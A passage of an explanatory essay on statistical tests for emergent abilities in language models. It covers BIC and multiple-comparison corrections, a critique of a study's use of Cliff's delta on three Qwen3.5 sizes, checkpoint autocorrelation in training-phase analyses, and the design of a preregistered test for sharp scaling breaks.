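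BIC, calculated from the deviance, favours a different fit depending on what counts as a data point. If the data points are the eight language models, BIC is 12.9 for the separate lines and about 18.4 for the flexible sigmoid, which favours a jump. If they are the 16,000 individual sums, the values are 50.9 and 48.8, which slightly favours the smooth curve. Counting models seems the better choice when the question is about a trend across models, but eight is very few for a criterion designed for large samples.

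All of these results account only for random variation in the choice of problems. GPT-3 was trained only once at each size, and the deviance does not include differences between seeds. If those differences made the true standard errors about 2.7 times as large as the sampling errors, the test would no longer reject even the plain sigmoid. Seeds usually matter less than that on ordinary benchmarks, but some abilities appear in only some runs, and nobody knows whether three-digit addition in a 13-billion-parameter model is one of them.

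The eight scores can rule out a plain sigmoid if luck in training had little effect on them, but not a smooth curve that climbs steeply between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, because there is no model between those sizes.

### Testing 210 tasks

A researcher who tests many tasks will find breaks by luck. If she tests all 210 BIG-bench tasks at the 5% level and none has a break, she should expect

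210 × 0.05 = 10.5

false positives. If the tests were independent, the number would usually fall between about 7 and 14. In practice it could vary much more, because the same few models take every test. An unusually good training run at one size could raise dozens of scores together and produce dozens of apparent breaks at the same place.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the cut-off for p to 0.00024. In the example with eight models and a known break, fitting two lines would have to remove 98.5% of the squared error left by fitting one, and most real breaks would probably fail the test. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the tasks that pass, which suits a researcher who wants a list of candidates for closer study.

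Wei and colleagues labelled 67 of the 210 tasks emergent, many more than the 10 expected false positives. But they sorted the curves by eye, so nobody knows how often their method would label a smooth but noisy curve emergent. The comparison would be fair only if the 67 tasks had passed a test with a known error rate.

### Three sizes of Qwen3.5

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strict statistical rule for emergence and shows how hard it is to apply. It calls an improvement between model sizes "strong emergence" only if a smoothly broken power law, the changepoint algorithm PELT and a method that looks for an elbow in a flexible curve all detect it at p < 0.01. The study tested 49 models in short simulated conversations in which GPT-5.5 played a person who needed emotional support. Claude Sonnet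 4.6 scored the replies on qualities such as whether their emotional tone matched the simulated user's.

Requiring three methods to agree makes false positives less likely. If the tests were independent and each had a 1% false positive rate, all three would be wrong only once in a million tries. But they would use the same scores, so one model that scored high by chance could cause a false positive in all three, and the combined rate could be anywhere up to 1%. Requiring agreement also makes a real break easier to miss, because all three tests have to detect it.

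Before scoring the models, Huang and colleagues predicted that emotional tone would improve gradually, as a power law. To test this within one family, they had three ordinary Qwen3.5 models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They say that fitting a broken power law needs at least five sizes, so they fitted straight lines on logarithmic axes instead. They plan to add models with 1 and 14 billion parameters, but five sizes would still be too few to test for a break. The full formula with one break has six constants, and even a five-constant version would fit five scores exactly.

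Huang and colleagues call the prediction of gradual improvement "definitively falsified" in all four model families they examined. They base this on Cliff's delta, an effect size that they calculate for pairs of models neighbouring in size. It is the probability that a random score from the larger model is higher than a random score from the smaller one, minus the probability of the reverse. They treat 0.5 as the threshold for emergence, and the largest delta in each family was between 0.53 and 0.91.

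Cliff's delta measures how clearly two models' scores differ, not whether the scaling curve bends. Suppose three equally spaced models average 6, 7 and 8 points out of 10, and each model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4. The averages form a straight line, but delta is about 0.92 at both steps, so a test based on delta would count this gradual improvement as emergent twice.

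The researchers also take the imperfect fit of the straight lines (R² between 0.76 and 0.86 on most of the qualities they scored) as a sign of jumps. With three models, a line leaves one degree of freedom, so even an R² of 0.86 has a p-value of about 0.24. That isn't enough to show that scores rise with size, let alone to distinguish a jump from noise or from scores levelling off near the top of the scale.

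Huang and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3.5 model mistakenly included its private reasoning in its replies in 72% of cases, the middle one in 43% and the largest in 28%. Some of the apparent gain in emotional skill may therefore come from fewer formatting failures. The reported effect sizes are also hard to reconcile, since one passage in the paper includes steps with deltas of 0.371 and 0.049 among its examples of steps of at least 0.5.

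Another analysis in the same study handles the problem of searching many results much better. It found a drop of 2.44 points between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in knowing when not to give advice. Because this was the largest change among 198 combinations of model transition and quality, Huang and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations, each with 198 changes produced by noise alone, and recorded the largest change in each. The typical largest change was 1.71 points, and only 13 simulations reached 2.44, giving a p-value of 0.0026. The analysis compares model generations rather than model sizes, but the method would work equally well for the steepest step in a large collection of scaling curves.

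### Breaks during training

Finding a break in one model's training takes much less compute than finding one across model sizes, because a single run can supply hundreds of checkpoints. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Hong and Hong trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to generate Shakespearean text one character at a time. They trained it with five random seeds for 600 epochs (passes through the training text) and generated 30,000 characters at each checkpoint.

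Between epochs 230 and 250, the average length of correctly spelled words began to climb from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of misspelled words peaked before falling sharply. Training loss showed nothing unusual. Hong and Hong describe these changes as similar to a phase transition.

Hong and Hong's main measure is the variance of the number of correct words in each stretch of 21 words, divided by the average number. They compare this ratio with 1, its value for a Poisson distribution, which describes rare and independent events. The ratio for correct words started near 1 and later fell below it, while the ratio for incorrect words did the reverse. They interpret this as the model switching from scattered successes to regular, structured usage.

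A simpler explanation is that the model was getting more words right. If each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the ratio for correct words is

21 × p × (1 − p) / (21 × p) = 1 − p,

and the ratio for incorrect words is p. When p rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.8. This is the same reversal, without any change in how regularly the words are spaced. The change may still have been abrupt, but the ratio adds less independent evidence than it appears to.

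Checkpoints also need different statistical tests from separately trained models, because each checkpoint develops from the one before it and their errors are correlated. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.9 and falls by the same factor with each further step, 600 checkpoints give about as much information about an average as 32 independent measurements. An ordinary F-test would treat them as 600 independent measurements and detect false breaks far too often.

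Even a perfect test for a break over training epochs would not show whether an ability depends on model size. Hong and Hong's model has the same number of parameters throughout, so a break at epoch 240 shows when that model changed, but not whether a smaller model would also have changed. They say they have not tested other model sizes. Neither generating more text from each checkpoint nor using Hartigan's dip test to look for clusters among runs of one size would add data from another model size.

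### A test that could convince a sceptic

No finite set of models can show a true discontinuity, so the researcher should test a claim about sharpness. A suitable null hypothesis is that the score needs more than a doubling of scale to climb from 10% to 90% of its full height. On a sigmoid, this climb takes 4.39 / b tenfold increases in scale, where b is the slope in log-odds per tenfold increase. The plain sigmoid fitted to GPT-3's addition scores has a slope of 3.4, so its climb takes a roughly 20-fold increase in scale. A climb within one doubling would require a slope of at least 14.6.

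The model sizes should be close together around the suspected break, and there should be many more of them than constants in the fitted curve. A flexible sigmoid with an added jump has six constants, including the location of the jump, so 12 sizes would leave six degrees of freedom. The sizes also have to extend well beyond the rise on both sides, or the data will not determine the curve's floor and ceiling.

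Testing a single model with 9.3 billion parameters on GPT-3's addition problems would help distinguish a smooth curve from a jump. The flexible sigmoid predicts about 2.4% accuracy at that size. The two separate lines predict 1.1% if the jump occurs at a larger size and 5.3% if it occurs at a smaller one. With 2,000 problems, the standard error is about 0.3 points, which is small enough to tell these predictions apart.

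To allow for luck in training, the researcher needs several runs at each size, each with a different random seed. Training five runs at each of three sizes between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, would take about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOPs, or about four-fifths of the compute used for the full 175-billion-parameter model. Researchers can use far less compute by looking for breaks in small models, as Caballero and colleagues did with addition, but those results may not carry over to large ones.

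Before seeing any scores, the researcher should write down the task, prompt, scoring rule and scale axis, along with the class of smooth curves that would count as no break. She should also decide how she will search for a break, and set the cut-off for declaring one by running that search on simulated smooth curves with realistic variation between seeds. A second set of simulations, with breaks of different sizes added, would show how often the test finds a real one. If it would usually miss a break large enough to matter, she needs more models or more runs before a negative result is much evidence against a break.
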